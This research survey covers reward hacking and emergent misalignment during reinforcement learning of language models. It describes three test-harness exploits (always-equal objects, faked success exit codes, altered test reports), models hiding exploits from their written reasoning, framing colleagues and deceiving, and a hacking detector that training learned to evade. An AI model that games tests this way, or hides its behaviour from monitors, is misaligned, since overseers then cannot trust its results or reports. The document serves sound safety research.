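In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) gave language models programming problems with hidden tests and left three loopholes in the test software. A model's program could return an object that counts as equal to any answer, end the test process with the exit code for success, or alter the test report. Passing this way earned the same reward as solving the problem.

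With a reward of 1 for each pass, the average reward is the share of problems solved plus the share passed by an exploit:

| | Solved | Passed by exploit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0% | 0.40 |
| After training, model A | 70% | 0% | 0.70 |
| After training, model B | 30% | 40% | 0.70 |

Model B has become worse at programming, but its reward curve can be identical to model A's. New problems would not reveal the difference if the same faulty software graded them. Better tests would reveal it, as would searching the programs the models write for known exploits. Both methods are easier than analysing hidden activity, but the search would miss exploits that nobody has thought of.

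A rise in reward can be ambiguous even when nobody has found an exploit. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier checks whether a program meets its formal specification. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, but the paper cautions that this does not by itself show that the model got better at verifying programs.

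### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes a list of active units hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the vector:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

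ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and dₖ is the direction of feature k. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + β(z₁ + z₂ + …), where the first term penalises errors in reconstructing h and the second penalises feature activity.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, and it also equals 2 times the third. Both versions are exact, but the penalty is 2.8β with two active features and 2β with one, so training favours the version with one.

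A person or another language model names a feature by looking for a common theme in the passages where the feature is most active. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that simpler methods can match or beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts, and that randomised baselines can get similar interpretability scores. A name is therefore a hypothesis that still needs testing, for example by steering the model with the feature.

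### Comparing features across checkpoints

The simplest way to compare checkpoints is to train one autoencoder on a reference model, freeze it, and apply it to the others, as *BLOCK-EM* (2026) does. Each feature then refers to the same direction in every checkpoint, so the analyst can plot its average activity over training. But the frozen autoencoder may have no feature for something the model learns later, and rising reconstruction error is a sign that this has happened.

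A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for several models, giving each feature a separate decoder direction for each model. If a feature's direction has norm 3 in the trained model and 1 in the original, its relative norm is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. A value near 1 means the feature is specific to the trained model, and 0.5 means both models share it equally.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used this measure on two Qwen models. They trained each model on the same mathematical data, once by reinforcement learning and once by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Most features stayed near 0.5 under both methods. Supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced many specialised features, which then settled. Reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

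The reinforcement-trained models also kept their other abilities better than the fine-tuned models did. On one set of science questions, the smaller model's score rose from 78.5% to 89.5% with reinforcement learning and fell to 51.8% with fine-tuning. To find features behind this benefit, the team looked at questions that the reinforcement-trained model answered correctly and the original did not. They kept the features that were more active in the trained model on every task. Disabling these features made the trained model worse, and amplifying them made the original better, so the features affect performance. But the benchmark scores come from finished models, so they cannot show whether the features changed before the scores did.

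Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared a model before and after it learned to call software tools, but not during training. In a test with 40 prompts, amplifying one feature specific to the trained model raised the share of responses that named a valid tool by 65 percentage points. But passing the model's activity through a crosscoder without amplifying any feature also raised that share, from 19% to about 50% on average. The model could evidently do much better than its normal score, so the feature may release an ability that depends on many other parts of the network.

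### Studies that follow transcripts

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the finer details of how models change during reinforcement learning as largely unexplored. Few studies record both behaviour and hidden activity during this training, and the best-known results come from transcripts.

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Golechha and colleagues' summary, models that learned to hack Anthropic's own coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to harmful or unethical behaviour elsewhere.

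Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the result with four open models. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the other, the models learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 artificial documents before reinforcement learning began. The team tracked the hacking rate throughout training. They tested every checkpoint of one run for misalignment, but only a single checkpoint from each of the others, taken just after hacking peaked.

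With the prompts, all four models learned to hack under most settings. With the documents alone, both Olmo models did and both GPT-OSS models did not. Misalignment was less consistent:

| Run trained on the documents | Average misalignment, six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

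In the first run, framing a colleague accounts for 65 / 6 = 10.8 of the 12.8 points, so the average is a poor summary of the model's behaviour. The team also trained control models with the loopholes closed. Even then, the smaller Olmo model became slightly more misaligned, which makes its high score harder to attribute to hacking. The increase was clearer in the larger model.

Some models worked on a genuine solution in their written reasoning, then submitted an exploit that the reasoning never mentioned. This happened more often when training included a stronger penalty for departing from the original model. An analyst who read only the reasoning would have missed these cases, which is one reason to examine hidden activity, though the team did not do so in this study.

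*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) also evaluated many checkpoints for hacking and for whether the models put it into words. It selected each checkpoint once the reward had risen by a set amount since the previous one. This saves effort but skips any stretch where the reward is flat, even though behaviour can change there. Adding a few checkpoints at fixed intervals would cover those stretches.

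### Features of transcripts in a game of Diplomacy

Yan and colleagues trained a large Qwen model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate by message and compete for territory. They compared a training run that improved with one that stalled, each with 25 batches of 128 games. They then passed the game transcripts through a second model, Gemma 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from its activity. These features therefore label behaviour in the text and give no direct evidence about Qwen's network.

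The two runs earned similar rewards until batch 9, but from batch 6 a classifier using 20 features could identify fairly reliably which run a game came from. Most of the difference came from a feature for the command that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful run learned to use that command properly. Counting uses of the command in the transcripts might have shown the same difference.

The three-batch lead is also a weaker warning than it sounds. A classifier that separates two runs shows that they differ, but the difference could be harmless, such as the length of their messages. The team knew which run was in trouble because they had seen its later rewards. With one run of each kind, they could not estimate how often such a difference would be a false alarm.

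The same features also pointed to a case of reward hacking. The model received a reward of 0.02 for each message in certain phases and 1 for each supply centre it gained, so 50 messages earned as much as one centre. Late in training, the successful run produced more and more duplicate messages, as well as more duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A keyword search confirmed both trends. Yan and colleagues suggest that the duplication spread from the rewarded action to a similar unrewarded one, though they did not test this by removing the reward for messages.

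The researchers tested whether the behaviours they had found were useful by adding ten of them to the prompt of an untrained model, which raised its average game score from 38.20 to 43.65. The paper reports ten games per condition and p = 0.006, but the published means and standard deviations give that value only with 20 games per condition. With ten, p would be about 0.06. The gain also came from advice in a prompt rather than from training, so it does not establish what caused the trained model to improve.

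Plausible descriptions did not always help people either. When volunteers judged which of two excerpts came from later in training, seven of the 12 descriptions based on groups of features improved their accuracy.

### Persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, contains both behavioural and neural evidence, but from different models. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train copies of o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Some copies were rewarded for accurate answers about code, health, law or car maintenance, and others for inaccurate ones. All except the copy rewarded for inaccurate health answers eventually reached the maximum reward. The copies rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned as training went on, and their written reasoning sometimes mentioned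 playing another character, such as a "bad boy".

For the internal analysis, the team switched to GPT-4o and supervised fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning in four steps:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts and record the activity of 2.1 million features.
2. Rank the features by how much their average activity increased, and keep the top 1,000.
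3. Steer the models with each of these features, and keep those that most strongly control misalignment.
4. Interpret the remaining features from the passages that activate them most.

The strongest of the final ten features was active mainly in speech by morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activity of fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. This is good evidence that the direction influences the behaviour.

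Wang and colleagues also propose the feature as an early warning of misalignment. They fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones. The feature became clearly more active with 5% bad examples, while misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Each measurement comes from a finished model, so the results show that the feature responds to a smaller share of bad data, not that it responds earlier in training. A model trained on 5% bad examples might never become misaligned, however long the feature stayed active.

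The feature was also more active in a model trained to hack coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it was more deceptive than before, so the feature's higher activity was not necessarily a false alarm.

Wang and colleagues think that the model learned such characters from its original training text and that fine-tuning amplifies them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar changes in several models, where fine-tuning amplified features for sarcasm and manipulation and suppressed those for refusal and empathy. However, most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with alignment, so an analyst who looked only at those with sinister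 names would get a distorted picture of what fine-tuning had changed.

### Behaviour and hidden activity in the same runs

Researchers often train reward-hacking detectors using models that already hack. For example, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) used a model fine-tuned on examples of hacking. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) instead built a detector before hacking appeared, then measured both hacking and hidden activity as reinforcement learning went on.

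Ustaomeroglu and Qu started with GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly ever hacked the coding tasks described earlier. A separate model wrote sample responses that used an exploit, considered and rejected one, or never considered one. They fed these responses to GPT-OSS-20B and trained an encoder to compress its hidden activity up to each token into a short vector. They trained one number in the vector to indicate hacking, and the whole vector to predict its own value at the next token. They then froze the encoder and applied it to a version of the model that hacked often, which Golechha and colleagues had trained for 360 steps.

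In 553 responses from that version, the detector separated hacking tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.995 (chance is 0.5). It flagged every response that contained a known exploit and 14 that did not. Ten of those 14 included reasoning about an exploit. In one, the model had settled on an exploit but stopped before submitting any code.

A second encoder, trained without labels for hacking, showed that within each response, activity moved towards patterns associated with hacking before the first token labelled as hacking. This early shift may reflect what the model had already written, because the labels began only when the model committed to an exploit, not when it was considering one.

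To test whether the activity affected hacking, Ustaomeroglu and Qu shifted the hidden vector in the direction that lowered the first detector's score whenever that score passed 0.5. On 64 problems, the number of hacked responses fell from 24 to zero. All 12 honest solutions remained and two more appeared, but more responses ended without an answer. Shifting the vector in the opposite direction increased hacking.

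The researchers then restarted reinforcement learning from the original model and ran it for 720 steps, with three seeds for each main condition. In one condition, training lowered the reward for responses that the detector flagged. Hacking stayed near zero, and these models solved more held-out problems honestly than models trained on the normal reward. Using an ordinary linear probe as the detector worked about as well, so the benefit did not depend on the more elaborate encoder.

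Ustaomeroglu and Qu tracked hacking at every step but re-tested the detectors only at steps 360 and 720, by feeding the same labelled responses through the newly trained models. Two points are too few to show whether the internal response to an exploit changes before hacking becomes common. Feeding those responses through a checkpoint every 20 steps of a run with the normal reward would show this much more clearly, and would keep the text constant while the network changed.

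OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that includes activation probes and a model-based reviewer, so the company does not rely on transcripts alone.

Using a detector during training can also make it less reliable. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised the detector's score directly, so training could lower the score by changing the model's hidden activity. By step 720, the original detector no longer flagged known examples of hacking, so a low score from such a model is not evidence that it has stopped hacking. When they instead lowered the reward for flagged responses, the detector still caught nearly all of the same examples.
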